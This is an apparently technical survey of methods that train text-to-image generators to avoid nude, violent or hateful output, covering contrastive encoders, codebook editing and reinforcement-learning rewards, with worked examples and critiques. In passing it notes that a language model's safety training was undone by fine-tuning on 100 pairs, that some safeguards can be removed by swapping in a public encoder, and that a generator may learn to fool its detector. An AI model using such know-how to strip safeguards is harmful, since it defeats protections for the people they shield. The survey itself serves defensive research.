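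They argue that the older losses transfer poorly, but their nudity results only partly support this. On SD-Turbo, NudeNet's detections fell from 876 to 98 with DUO, 16 with AlignGuard's loss and 6 with the new loss. The problem is clearer for faces. On another fast generator, a detector recognised Angelina Jolie in 79.7% of images before training. DUO reduced this to 28.1%, AlignGuard's loss to 34.4% and the new loss to 18.8%.

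### Safe-CLIP

Researchers can also use pairs to fix the encoders instead of the denoiser. In *Safe-CLIP*, Poppi, Poppi and colleagues (2023) built 165,000 quadruples, each with a safe image v, its caption t, an unsafe caption t* and an unsafe image v*. The safe photographs and captions come from COCO. To generate the unsafe captions, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2-Chat on 100 hand-curated pairs of safe and unsafe sentences, which was enough to undo its safety training.

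DPO then improved this caption writer, using an automatic ranking in place of human preferences. For each safe caption, the language model wrote two versions meant to be unsafe. Each version's score was its CLIP similarity to the safe caption, plus 1 if GPT-3.5 classified it as unsafe. An unsafe version with a similarity of 0.6 therefore scores 1.6 and ranks above a harmless one with 0.9. The ranking favors unsafe text because the aim is to create training material. An image generator prone to explicit output then produced images from the unsafe captions.

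Safe-CLIP doesn't use a preference loss on the images. It trains a text encoder T and an image encoder V against frozen originals T₀ and V₀. One loss moves unsafe items to where their safe counterparts used to be, and another keeps safe items in place:

L_redirect = −cos(T(t*), T₀(t)) − cos(V(v*), V₀(v))

L_preserve = −cos(T(t), T₀(t)) − cos(V(v), V₀(v))

Two further losses compare text with images, as CLIP's training did. One matches each unsafe caption to the safe photograph and each unsafe image to the safe caption. The other preserves the match between safe captions and safe photographs. After training, an unsafe prompt should reach Stable Diffusion as if it were the safe version.

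With Safe-CLIP's text encoder, Stable Diffusion v1.4 produced inappropriate images for 3.6% of the dataset's unsafe captions, down from 26.2%. On I2P, the rate fell only from 35.7% to 22.2%. The training captions resemble COCO captions, while I2P's prompts are long strings of art terms written by real users, so the encoder probably generalises only partly to these prompts. Safe Latent Diffusion's strong setting did better on I2P, at 13.5%, but it raised the FID on COCO from 14.7 to 19.2, while Safe-CLIP raised it to 15.7.

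Poppi and colleagues argue that users can't disable their method by editing the generation code. For Stable Diffusion this protection is weak, because the denoiser is unchanged and anyone can restore the original CLIP encoder, which is public.

### A self-improving codebook

Some newer generators build an image by predicting visual tokens one after another, as a language model predicts words, instead of removing noise. Each token refers to a row in a codebook, a table of vectors that stand for small image patterns. Many of these models can also answer questions about images. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* (2026) uses that ability to find unsafe images without annotators.

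The model draws images for a set of prompts and then classifies each one as harmful or not. For every prompt that led to a harmful image, it writes a version with the unsafe terms replaced and draws that too. The method then collects the codebook vectors behind the K tokens of each image, which gives a table F_unsafe for one prompt and F_safe for the other. With n pairs, the average difference is

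E = (1/n) × Σ (F_unsafe − F_safe)

Differences in background should mostly cancel out in the average, leaving the harm. A singular value decomposition, which sorts the directions in E by how much of it they account for, gives the k most important ones. These directions span the harmful subspace. If the columns of V_k are these directions and W is the codebook, the cleaned codebook is

W_clean = W × (I − V_k V_kᵀ)

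This removes the part of each codebook vector that lies in the harmful subspace. For example, if the only harmful direction is (0.6, 0.8), the vector (1, 0) has a harmful part of (0.36, 0.48). Removing that part leaves (0.64, −0.48), which is perpendicular to the harmful direction. In tests with sexual prompts, k = 8 gave a good balance between safety and image quality.

The cut also damages ordinary pictures, lowering caption match on harmless prompts from 30.48 to 26.11. The method therefore fine-tunes the codebook on safe images, but restricts the changes to directions that barely occur in E so that training can't bring the harm back. This raised the caption match to 30.19.

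The process then repeats with more pairs. For sexual prompts from I2P, the share of images flagged fell from 12.8% to 6.6% after the first round, 4.6% after the second and 4.1% after the third. Further rounds brought no real gain. A single round with all 300 pairs reached 4.7%, so most of the benefit comes from the pairs rather than the repetition.

The table compares this method with Safe-CLIP on I2P. The codebook results are for Janus-Pro 1B, a model that both takes in and generates images. The comparison is rough because the researchers used different generators and combined NudeNet and Q16 in different ways.

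| Category | Safe-CLIP | Self-improving codebook |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 41.4% → 23.6% | 38% → 19% |
| Harassment | 32.4% → 21.1% | 31% → 15% |
| Violence | 43.7% → 26.7% | 39% → 21% |
| Self-harm | 42.1% → 26.8% | 40% → 23% |
| Sexual content | 24.8% → 15.9% | 12% → 4% |
| Shocking images | 52.2% → 32.7% | 53% → 32% |
| Illegal activity | 35.7% → 21.4% | 25% → 17% |

### Is the safe twin always preferable?

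Liu and colleagues assume that the best response to an unsafe prompt is always a similar safe image. This assumption is most convincing when a harmless prompt produces nudity. *Safe Autoregressive Image Generation with Iterative Self-Improving Codebooks* gives the example "A painting of a gorgeous woman". The user didn't ask for nudity, so a clothed version of the same painting is safer and fits the prompt just as well.

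The assumption fails if the losing image is harmless. Q16 and NudeNet flagged only 51% of the images that unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.5 generated from AlignGuard's unsafe test prompts. These classifiers miss some harmful images, but many of the other 49% are probably acceptable. When both images in a pair are acceptable, the one that matches the prompt is better, but AlignGuard's first loss term treats it as the loser. Safe-CLIP has a milder version of this problem. In a study, 20 participants judged only 73.2% of its supposedly unsafe images to be unsafe.

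The codebook method checks each image before making a pair, but the check is imperfect. On sexual content, the model agreed with human judges 83% of the time, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.55. Kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, so 0.55 is moderate, although the paper reports high consistency. Human labels didn't improve results for pornography, but they lowered the flagged share from 12% to 10% for hate speech and from 17% to 14% for fraud.

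The two images in a pair may also differ in skin tone, and the preference loss doesn't distinguish that difference from nudity. If the safe image shows lighter skin in half of the pairs and darker skin in the other half, the effects cancel. If it shows lighter skin in 70% of pairs and darker skin in the rest, the initial push towards lighter skin is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times as strong as if it showed lighter skin in every pair. Such an imbalance is plausible because Stable Diffusion associates nudity with some groups more than others, as the "japanese body" example showed. Liu and colleagues checked that AlignGuard's images remained about as varied as before, but the average skin tone could shift without changing that measure.

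The same reasoning applies to pose and style. SDEdit reduces the problem by keeping the layout, and Patel and colleagues found that the amount of added noise made little difference to the results. In Safe-CLIP, by contrast, every safe image is a photograph and every unsafe one is synthetic, so the image encoder could partly learn to tell photographs from generated ones. A test with real images suggests that it learned more than this. When Poppi and colleagues used unsafe captions to search a mix of safe and explicit web images, the top result was explicit 57.1% of the time with the original CLIP and 8.4% with Safe-CLIP.

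AlignGuard's pairs are more likely to differ in mood. Its instructions for rewriting captions call for a "very positive statement" and allow the new caption to mean the opposite of the old one. One of its prompts describes bleeding people in a concentration camp. A cheerful image for that prompt could be more offensive than a grim one and would be useless for teaching history.

Images for harmless prompts can get worse as well. Liu and colleagues point out that a kitchen with knives is safe while a threat with a knife isn't. But their instructions to the language model list harmless uses of "gun", such as anti-war graffiti and children with toy guns, as bad examples. Since the rewriting step then removes the harmful subject, guns will appear mostly in losing images. The generator may learn to avoid guns altogether, and tests on everyday COCO captions would hardly show it.

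Even I2P contains prompts that describe nothing obviously unsafe. One under "illegal activity" describes a woman drinking an iced latte in an art student's apartment, with pancakes and berries. A method that pairs images by prompt category alone would still have to make a "safer" version of that scene. Checking the image first, as the codebook method does, would avoid many of these pairs.

"Dressed" is an obvious counterpart to "naked", but other subjects have no such counterpart. Patel and colleagues call preference losses ill-defined for removing an object such as a church, because nothing in particular should replace it. They drop the preferred image from the loss, push the generator away from the unwanted one, and use a separate term to preserve everything else.

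## Detector scores and text directions as rewards in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the generator produces new images throughout training, so the feedback reflects its current mistakes, whereas image pairs made before training reflect its original ones. An automatic objective scores each finished image, and an update makes the denoising steps that produced the better-scoring images more probable. The developer needs only the score, not its gradient, so even a closed commercial detector can supply the reward.

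### Denoising as a series of decisions

*Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) calls its version of this method denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO). In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. DDPO treats the generator as the policy. The situation at step t consists of the prompt c, the time step and the latent z_t, and the action is the next latent, z_{t−1}. The reward is 0 until the last step, where it equals r(x, c), the score of the finished image x.

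Dividing the process into steps makes the mathematics manageable. The probability of a whole image is hard to compute, but a single step is simpler, because the sampler calculates a mean μ_θ for the next latent and adds Gaussian noise with variance σ_t². This gives

log p_θ(z_{t−1} | z_t, c) = −‖z_{t−1} − μ_θ(z_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ_t²) + constant

Training therefore needs a sampler that adds fresh noise at each step. The gradient of the expected reward J is

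∇J = E[ r(x, c) × Σ_t ∇ log p_θ(z_{t−1} | z_t, c) ]

Suppose one number in the latent has a mean of 0.40 and a σ_t of 0.1, and the noise brings it to 0.50. The log-probability of that outcome rises with the mean at a rate of (0.50 − 0.40) / 0.1² = 10. If the finished image earns a reward of 0.3, this step pushes the mean up with a strength of 3. A reward of −0.3 would push it down equally strongly. Most of the pushes from a single image are unrelated to safety, but these tend to cancel over many images, leaving the changes that raise the reward.

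Generating images is slow, so DDPO can use each batch for several updates. When it does, it multiplies each denoising step's contribution by the ratio ρ = p_θ / p_old, where p_θ is the step's probability under the current parameters and p_old is its probability under the parameters that generated the image. This correction becomes inaccurate when the two sets of parameters differ too much, so Black and colleagues limit how far ρ can move from 1.

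*Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) credits Black and colleagues and two other groups with first formulating denoising as a decision process for fine-tuning. Black and colleagues' method, DDPO, follows an earlier derivation by Fan and Lee. Fan and Lee used a similar method to make a generator's images match its training data more closely, and DDPO extended the approach to any reward.

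Black and colleagues used rewards that included the size of the compressed image file and the LAION aesthetic score. A third reward, which needed no new human labels, used the vision-language model LLaVA to describe the generated image and a language measure to compare the description with the prompt. Black and colleagues point out that a developer could ask the vision-language model any question, which would include questions about harm.

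### Comparing images within a group

Raw rewards cause trouble when they are all positive, because every image then makes its own steps more probable, including the worst one in the batch. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method from language-model training, compares images made from the same prompt. The generator draws K images, and each reward r_k becomes an advantage:

A_k = (r_k − r̄) / (s + δ)

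Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, s is its standard deviation, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. For example, four images with rewards of 0.20, 0.24, 0.28 and 0.32 have a mean reward of 0.26 and a standard deviation of about 0.0447, so their advantages are about −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Training makes the steps that produced the last two images more probable and those that produced the first two less probable.

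Multiplying every reward by ten gives 2.0, 2.4, 2.8 and 3.2. The mean becomes 2.6 and the standard deviation 0.447, but the advantages don't change. Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change them either. A developer using GRPO therefore can't strengthen training by scaling up the whole reward. When the reward has several terms, only their relative sizes matter.

Because advantages are scaled by each group's mean and standard deviation, rewards of 0.2600, 0.2604, 0.2608 and 0.2612 give advantages of about −1.34 to 1.34, even though the differences may be only noise in the scoring model. If all four images are pornographic, the least explicit still gets a positive advantage, which helps only because the next group may be slightly milder. If a yes-or-no detector flags all four, every advantage is 0 and the generator learns nothing from that prompt, a problem that a graded score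 avoids.

GRPO then maximises a clipped objective, averaged over images and denoising steps:

L = E[ min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A) ]

With A = 1.34 and ε = 0.0001, raising ρ above 1.0001 at this step does not increase the objective any further. This limit is tight, but training repeats the process many thousands of times with new images.

### SafeDiffusion-R1: rewarding a safer version of the prompt

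SafeDiffusion-R1 (Kumar et al.) applies GRPO to Stable Diffusion v1.4. Its reward starts with two short lists of anchor phrases. The safe phrases are "a safe", "a non-violent, non-sexual image", "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", "an image with no nudity, no gore, no weapons" and "appropriate image". (The first looks like a mistake, since "a safe" normally means a strongbox.) The unsafe phrases are "explicit sexual content and nudity", "pornographic material" and "an image with naked people engaged in sexual acts".

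HPSv2's text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding of length 1. Averaging each list gives z̄_safe and z̄_unsafe, and the safety direction is their difference, rescaled to length 1:

v = (z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe) / ‖z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe‖

The computer calculates v once, before training. A prompt counts as unsafe if the dot product of its embedding z_c with v is below 0, which happens when the prompt is more similar on average to the unsafe phrases than to the safe ones. For example, a prompt with an average similarity of 0.22 to the unsafe phrases and 0.19 to the safe ones counts as unsafe.

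For a safe prompt, the reward is the dot product of z_c with the image's embedding z_x. For an unsafe prompt, the method first moves the prompt's embedding along the safety direction by an amount α:

z′_c = (z_c + α × v) / ‖z_c + α × v‖

r = z_x · z′_c

The generator still receives the original prompt, but its image has to match a different target, so it learns to respond to an unsafe request with a safer picture.

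A two-dimensional example shows how α changes the reward. Let the prompt be (1, 0) and the safety direction (−0.6, 0.8). Their dot product is −0.6, so the prompt counts as unsafe. An unsafe image at (1, 0) matches the prompt, and a safer one lies at (0.8, 0.6). Without steering, the unsafe image scores 1 and the safer one 0.8. Steering moves the target to (1 − 0.6α, 0.8α) before rescaling. The unsafe image then scores 1 − 0.6α, while the safer one still scores 0.8 because the changes to the two terms of its dot product cancel out. The safer image scores higher once α exceeds 1/3. At α = 0.5, the value Kumar and colleagues use, the rescaled rewards are 0.87 for the unsafe image and 0.99 for the safer one.

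Rescaling divides the reward of every image for a given prompt by the same number, and GRPO ignores such factors. Apart from the effect of δ, the advantages therefore depend only on

z_x · z_c + α × (z_x · v)

The first part of the reward measures how well the image matches the prompt, and the second measures how far the image lies in the direction of safety. The weight α sets how much prompt match to give up for a given gain in safety.

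Kumar and colleagues describe two versions of this reward. In their equation, steering applies only to unsafe prompts, but in their algorithm box it applies to every prompt, with no safety test. This difference matters for fidelity because, under the second version, a picture of a boxing match or a statue would also earn extra reward for resembling "a wholesome, PG-rated photo", even if its prompt would pass the safety test.

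### Training SafeDiffusion-R1

GRPO needs prompts but no training images. Kumar and colleagues had Grok, xAI's chatbot, write about 1,900 nudity prompts. They added more than 7,100 harmless prompts in the style of GenEval, which specify the number, position or colour of objects. One experiment used more than 30,000 prompts from AlignGuard's dataset instead.

For each prompt, the generator draws several images from the same starting noise, so they differ only because of the noise the sampler adds during denoising. According to the paper's appendix, the main experiments used groups of 16 images and the comparison runs used groups of 4. Training skips the first 10 of the 50 denoising steps, which are the noisiest. It updates only a LoRA with about 2.4 million parameters, less than 0.3% of the denoiser. A KL divergence penalty discourages large departures from the generator's earlier behaviour.

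Kumar and colleagues chose GRPO because rewards vary widely between prompts. Harmless prompts score about 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit images for unsafe prompts score less than 0.08 under the steered reward. They argue that without normalisation within each group, the unsafe prompts would dominate the updates and cause over-correction.

The trained generator produced 31 NudeNet detections on the I2P prompts, compared with 646 before training. The improvement also carried over to other samplers. Kumar and colleagues tried nine samplers, including some that add no noise between steps, on 2,258 test prompts, and the mean unsafe score fell to nearly zero with every sampler.

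### What happened to fidelity

The overall GenEval score rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. The table also gives results for a version that Kumar and colleagues trained only on nudity prompts.

| GenEval task | Unmodified | Nudity prompts only | Nudity and GenEval-style prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One object | 97.81% | 96.88% | 99.06% |
| Two objects | 39.65% | 43.94% | 61.36% |
| Counting | 31.56% | 35.00% | 30.00% |
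| Colours | 74.73% | 78.19% | 76.33% |
| Positions | 3.00% | 4.00% | 9.75% |
| Two objects with a colour each | 5.75% | 6.75% | 10.50% |
| Overall | 42.08% | 44.12% | 47.83% |

Nearly two thirds of the overall gain comes from the two-object task. The model was also trained on thousands of prompts that resemble the test and rewarded for matching them, so most of the gain probably comes from that practice rather than from safety training. The nudity-only version is a fairer check on whether safety training does damage. Its score rose by 2 points, which could be partly due to chance, but there is no sign of harm to these abilities.

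FID on COCO captions worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, while caption match hardly changed (0.313 to 0.311). The pictures still fit their captions, but as a group they look less like the real photographs. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on synthetic images. That can't be the full explanation, because ESD also trains on latents from the generator itself, and its FID in the same table is only 40.73. The reward may have contributed, because HPSv2 is trained to predict which images people find attractive, and a generator trained to raise this score could drift towards a polished style that ordinary photographs lack.

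The choice of anchor phrases can do far more damage. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the short lists with longer ones drafted by ChatGPT, the GenEval score fell to 10.8%. Perfect results on drawing a single named object would alone give an overall score of 16.7%, so the generator often failed at even that task.

### Why a purely negative reward fails

Kumar and colleagues also compared the steered reward with other designs. The main alternative, which they call SafeCLIP after the retrained encoder, rewards an image for matching a harmless prompt and penalises it for matching a harmful one. The unsafe score in the table is NudeNet's average on nudity prompts, and lower is better.

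| Reward | Harmless prompts | Harmful prompts | Caption match | FID | Unsafe score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (unmodified generator) | – | – | 27.07 | 90.91 | 0.99 |
| SafeCLIP | 2,000 | 1,900 | 28.41 | 91.84 | 0.700 |
| SafeCLIP | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.76 | 99.59 | 0.246 |
| SafeCLIP | 100,000 | 1,900 | 28.23 | 93.27 | 0.816 |
| SafeCLIP plus a LLaVA penalty | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.44 | 103.40 | 0.151 |
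| Penalty for matching harmful prompts only | 0 | 1,500 | 23.31 | 167.49 | 0.018 |
| Steered reward | 7,000 | 1,900 | 28.74 | 98.52 | 0.002 |

The unmodified generator's FID is 90.91 here but 37.35 in the COCO test, so the figures are comparable only within this table.

The penalty-only reward made the generator safe by ruining its pictures, which became blurred and lost their colours and structure. The plane example shows why. If the reward is minus the match with the prompt (1, 0), the safer image at (0.8, 0.6) scores −0.8, while anything at (−1, 0) scores the maximum of 1. The reward is therefore highest for the image least like the prompt, whether or not it shows anything recognisable. The steered reward is instead highest at a nearby target, about (0.87, 0.50) when α = 0.5.

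Harmless prompts also matter, and the penalty-only run had none. SafeCLIP also penalises images for matching harmful prompts, but its images kept their quality, presumably because the generator was also rewarded for drawing harmless prompts well. More harmless prompts aren't always better. With 100,000 of them, fewer than 2% of all prompts were harmful, which may be why nudity barely declined.

The best evidence for steering is a comparison of the steered reward with plain SafeCLIP when both use 7,000 harmless and 1,900 harmful prompts. The unsafe score is 0.002 with steering and 0.246 without it, while caption match and FID are almost identical.

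Adding LLaVA's fixed penalty for harmful images lowered the unsafe score but raised the FID. Kumar and colleagues attribute the higher FID to the penalty's "discrete, non-differentiable nature", but non-differentiability can't explain it, since GRPO never differentiates the reward.

A large penalty on one image may keep the generator from learning which of the others best match the prompt. Suppose three of four images earn about 0.3 and the fourth loses 5 points. After subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation, the advantages are about 0.58 for each of the three and −1.73 for the fourth. If the three differ by 0.02 in how well they match the prompt, their advantages differ by less than 0.01, so the generator learns almost nothing about prompt match from this group. Increasing the penalty from 5 to 50 would barely change the main advantages but would shrink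 that small difference further.

### A detector's probability as the reward

SafeDiffusion-R1 compares images with text. Vysotskyi, Kohut and colleagues (2026), in *Critic-Guided Reinforcement Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion*, reward the generator for satisfying a detector instead. They use Falconsai's publicly available classifier, which gives the probability p_unsafe that an image contains sexual content, and set

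r(x) = 1 − p_unsafe(x)

An image with a 30% probability of being unsafe earns 0.7. Unlike GRPO, the method doesn't need several images for each prompt. It subtracts the prediction of a second network, the critic, which estimates from an unfinished picture what the final reward will be:

A_t = r(x) − V(z_t, c, t)

Suppose the finished image receives a reward of 0.7. If the critic predicted 0.5 at an early step, that step's advantage is 0.2, and training makes the action taken there more likely. If it predicted 0.8 at a later step, the advantage is −0.1, and training makes that action less likely.

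Subtracting the critic's prediction doesn't bias the training. At each step, the prediction depends only on the current latent, prompt and time step, not on the next latent that the sampler draws. It therefore multiplies an average that is always zero:

E[∇ log p_θ] = ∫ p_θ × ∇ log p_θ = ∇ ∫ p_θ = ∇1 = 0

A good prediction reduces the random variation in the updates. Vysotskyi and colleagues tested this by training with the LAION aesthetic score as the reward. The updates varied less than with plain DDPO, and the reward rose faster and higher.

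The reward comes from the finished image, and the critic corrects it for how promising the image already looked. The paper's description of the critic as a source of dense feedback throughout denoising is therefore only partly right. Comparing the critic's predictions immediately before and after a step would credit that step more directly, but the formula doesn't do this.

The critic decodes each noisy latent into an image and passes it to a CLIP-based classifier that also receives the time step. In a test on pictures of 20 kinds of object, the critic identified the correct class from unfinished images 43% of the time, compared with 30% for a version without the time step. It can still be useful as a baseline despite being wrong more than half the time.

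Vysotskyi and colleagues made their prompts by having LLaVA caption images from a dataset of drawings and photographs, many of them sexual. They asked it to describe any nudity or suggestive poses in detail. They then trained a LoRA for Stable Diffusion v1.5. Each run took two to five hours on one processor, depending on the concept.

NudeNet made 40 detections on I2P, compared with the 743 that Vysotskyi and colleagues list for unmodified Stable Diffusion v1.4 and the 123 they list for ESD. The total is close to SafeDiffusion-R1's 31, but 17 of the 40 are exposed female breasts and only 14 are feet, bellies or armpits, which make up 27 of SafeDiffusion-R1's detections. Falconsai's classifier outputs a single probability that doesn't specify which body parts matter, and it may flag some of them less readily than NudeNet does.

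The reward also doesn't measure whether the picture matches the prompt or how good it looks, so a picture of a blank wall would earn nearly the maximum reward. In practice, the generator usually redrew the scene plausibly, perhaps because training changes it so gradually. Vysotskyi and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no term for preserving the generator's other abilities, and that the generator could learn to fool the detector.

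The effect of that omission is clearest in the experiments on removing objects. Across 20 classes, the generator's images contained no recognisable target 95.4% of the time, the best result in the comparison. But a classifier recognised the other classes only 81.6% of the time on average, and 64.8% when the target was fish. Another method, SalUn, removed the target less reliably (86.9%) but preserved the other classes much better (96.4%).

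Training to reduce nudity may also have made images match their prompts less closely. The caption-match score was 30.27, compared with 31.34 for Stable Diffusion v1.4. Vysotskyi and colleagues suggest that the decline mainly concerns prompts with suggestive language, but they measured it on 30,000 general prompts, so it could equally reflect a slight loss on ordinary requests.

### A small policy that decides how strongly to intervene

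Reinforcement learning can also train a separate controller while the generator's parameters stay frozen. Modular Energy Steering used a fixed cut-off to decide when to correct an image. *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning* (Han and Lee, 2026) replaces such rules with a small network, of about 0.8 million parameters, that learns how strongly to intervene at each point. (Han and Lee are not the Han and Li who wrote *ForceForget*.)

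Like Safe Latent Diffusion, the method compares noise predictions made without a prompt, with the user's prompt and with a description of harm. The differences give a prompt direction and a harm direction:

Δ_prompt = ε_with − ε_without

Δ_harm = ε_harm − ε_without

For each number in the latent, the method intervenes only if both directions have the same sign and Δ_harm is at least 0.05 in size. The amount to remove, d, has their common sign and the smaller of their two sizes. The policy chooses a strength a between 0 and 1, and the new prediction is

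ε_new = ε_guided − 3 × a × d

With predictions of 0.20, 0.30 and 0.34, the two directions are 0.10 and 0.14, so d is 0.10. Ordinary guidance at a scale of 7.5 gives 0.95. The policy can lower this to 0.80 with a = 0.5 or 0.65 with a = 1.

This correction is mild. Guidance adds 7.5 × Δ_prompt to the unprompted prediction, and the policy can subtract at most 3 × Δ_prompt, which lowers the effective guidance scale from 7.5 to 4.5 for the affected numbers. Unlike Safe Latent Diffusion, the policy never pushes the picture away from the harm. It also acts at only nine of the 50 steps.

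That makes the method's success somewhat surprising. Kumar and colleagues tested samplers at a guidance scale of 5, and unmodified Stable Diffusion still had unsafe scores above 0.6 on nudity prompts, so lowering the scale alone would probably not be enough. Han and Lee's correction leaves some numbers at full strength while reducing others, and this change of balance may matter more than the overall reduction.

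### The policy's observations and rewards

The harm score combines NudeNet (weight 0.4) and OpenAI's moderation service (weight 0.6). Calling both at every intervention would be slow, so Han and Lee train a small network, the probe, to predict the combined score from the estimated clean latent. They train it on 5,000 image generations made without intervention.

For the older generators, the policy receives just 34 numbers. Thirty-two are statistics of the latent and the predicted noise, such as means and standard deviations, and the other two are the probe's score and the time step. The statistics don't show what is in the picture, so the policy probably relies heavily on the score. A memory component lets it use earlier scores and interventions.

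Its reward has six terms:

| Term | When it applies | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in the probe's harm score | Each intervention | 0.1 early on, rising to 1.0 |
| Intervention cost, 0.01 × a² | Each intervention | −0.1 |
| Squared distance from the latent that ordinary guidance would have produced | Each intervention | −0.05 |
| LAION aesthetic score | Finished image | 1.0 |
| Harm score from the two detectors | Finished image | −1.0 |
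| CLIP match with the original prompt | Finished image | 0.5 |

For example, suppose the first weight is 0.5 and the harm score falls from 0.60 to 0.45. This drop adds 0.075 to the reward. The penalty for an intervention strength of 0.8 subtracts 0.00064, and a squared distance of 0.5 subtracts another 0.025, so the reward for the intervention is about 0.049.

The weight on the harm score rises over time because early estimates of the finished image are unreliable. The CLIP similarity between the estimate and the finished image passes 0.90 only when 15 of the 50 steps remain.

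The policy's selectivity more likely comes from the distance term than from the intervention cost, which Han and Lee credit. With their weights, the intervention cost can never exceed 0.001, which is tiny compared with the other terms. Stable Diffusion's latent contains 16,384 numbers, and changing each by 0.01 gives a squared distance of 1.64 and a penalty of 0.08.

### How much the policy adds

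Han and Lee trained the policy on 1,400 I2P prompts and 1,400 COCO captions, then tested safety on 647 other I2P prompts. They also rewrote these test prompts with established attack methods. The table shows the share of images with a harm score above 0.5.

| Method | SD v1.5, ordinary | SD v1.5, attacked | SD v3, ordinary | SD v3, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 41% | 49% | 44% | 52% |
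| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 23% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| SAFREE | 21% | 20% | 23% | 23% |
| Learned policy | 21% | 17% | 23% | 19% |

The policy roughly halves the unsafe share on ordinary prompts, but SAFREE does the same without training. The policy's lead appears only on the attacked prompts. The policy's first figure may be slightly too high, because another table in the paper gives 19% for the same test, and the results for the seven harm categories also average 19% when weighted by the number of prompts. On ordinary prompts, Q16, which was not used in training, flagged 20% of the policy's images and 23% of SAFREE's.

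The case for the policy is stronger on fidelity. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, the FID rose from 14.43 to 15.76 with the policy, compared with 17.12 for SAFREE and 18.79 for Safe Latent Diffusion. The CLIP match fell from 0.33 to 0.30, compared with 0.29 for the other two methods.

Han and Lee also removed parts of the method one at a time. Without the rewards during denoising, the unsafe share on ordinary prompts was 31%, against 19% for the full method in the same table. A single reward at the end evidently gave the policy too little information about which interventions had helped. Without the final reward, the unsafe share rose only to 22%, but the FID reached 18.43. A constant strength of 0.5 did worse than the learned policy on both safety and FID, so adapting the strength to the picture helps.

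The effect of intervening less often is harder to interpret. Intervening at every step left 17% of images unsafe, compared with 21% at every fifth step and 34% at every sixth. Han and Lee attribute the jump at every sixth step to harmful content having more time to develop between interventions. But going from every step to every fifth removed about 40 interventions and raised the unsafe share by only 4 percentage points, while going from every fifth to every sixth removed just one of the remaining nine. Differences between training runs might explain the jump, and repeated runs would help settle this.

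The policy can also respond to changes during generation. In one test, an attacker started with a safe prompt, then switched to a sexual one and altered the latent slightly. When the switch came halfway through, 72% of the unmodified generator's images were unsafe, compared with 58% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 33% for the policy. When it came with only 15 steps left, 48% of the policy's images were unsafe. This ability has limited practical value, because someone with enough access to alter the latent could probably switch the policy off.

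The probe can recognise only the harms that its two source detectors recognise. The policy also sets a single strength along a single harm direction, which Han and Lee acknowledge may not be enough when a prompt combines several kinds of harm that need different corrections.

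## How weights inside the harm score decide which images count as harmful

Images can be harmful in several ways, so an automatic objective often has to combine several signals into one harm score. A common method multiplies each signal by a weight, adds the results and classifies the image as harmful if the sum exceeds a threshold. Two developers with the same detectors and threshold can therefore classify the same image differently if they choose different weights.

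### A statue and a battlefield

The policy that Han and Lee trained to steer Stable Diffusion uses a harm score of this kind:

s = λ × s_nude + (1 − λ) × s_mod

NudeNet supplies the nudity score s_nude, OpenAI's moderation service supplies s_mod, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. An image counts as harmful if its harm score s is above 0.5.

In an invented example, a picture of a nude marble statue has a nudity score of 0.9 and a moderation score of 0.2, while a picture of a bloody battlefield scores 0.05 and 0.85. With λ = 0.7, the statue's harm score is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. The table gives the results for other weights.

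| λ | Statue | Battlefield | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.69 | 0.29 | Statue only |
| 0.43 | 0.501 | 0.506 | Both |
| 0.4 | 0.48 | 0.53 | Battlefield only |
| 0.3 | 0.41 | 0.61 | Battlefield only |

The statue's score is 0.2 + 0.7λ, so it counts as harmful when λ is above about 0.429. The battlefield's score is 0.85 − 0.8λ, so it counts as harmful when λ is below 0.4375. At least one of the two pictures therefore counts as harmful at every value of λ. A museum that wanted to allow both would have to raise the threshold or change the detectors.

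The choice of λ doesn't affect many images, because when both scores are on the same side of 0.5, every weighted average of them is too. The weights matter only when one score is above 0.5 and the other is below, as can happen with art, war photography and medical pictures.

Han and Lee set λ to 0.4, which would make the battlefield harmful and the statue harmless. At this weight NudeNet contributes at most 0.4, so even an image with the maximum nudity score needs a moderation score above 0.17 to cross the threshold. A moderation score above 0.83 is enough without any nudity. Most pornography would probably still count as harmful, because the moderation service also covers sexual content. The main effect of the weight is that nudity doesn't count as harmful when the service gives it a low score. That may be a sensible policy towards art, but Han and Lee don't explain why they chose 0.4 or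 report results for other values.

The paper also doesn't make clear what the larger weight applies to. It lists the moderation endpoint as "text-moderation-latest", an OpenAI model that accepts only text, and doesn't explain how this model scored images.

### How the weight affects training

The same weight also shapes what the policy learns through the probe, the network that predicts the harm score during denoising. Han and Lee train the probe's output g with the loss

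L = CE(g, y) + 0.1 × (g − s)²

where y is 1 if s is above 0.5 and 0 otherwise, and CE is the cross-entropy, a standard penalty for wrong yes-or-no predictions. The squared error is too weak to outweigh the yes-or-no target. For the statue, with s = 0.48, the output that minimises the loss is 0, and for the battlefield, with s = 0.53, it is 1. A difference of 0.05 in the harm score becomes the largest possible difference in the target. With λ = 0.5 the scores would be 0.55 and 0.45, and the two targets would swap.

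A real probe can't always tell such images apart, so its outputs would often fall in between. Han and Lee report an average difference of only 0.03 between the probe's output and s, which suggests that borderline images were rare in their data or that the probe didn't fit the yes-or-no targets so closely.

The reward for the finished image subtracts s itself, so the statue still lowers the reward by 0.48 even though it counts as harmless. In this reward, λ sets the relative weight of each harm. With λ = 0.4, lowering the moderation score by 0.10 raises the reward as much as lowering the nudity score by 0.15.

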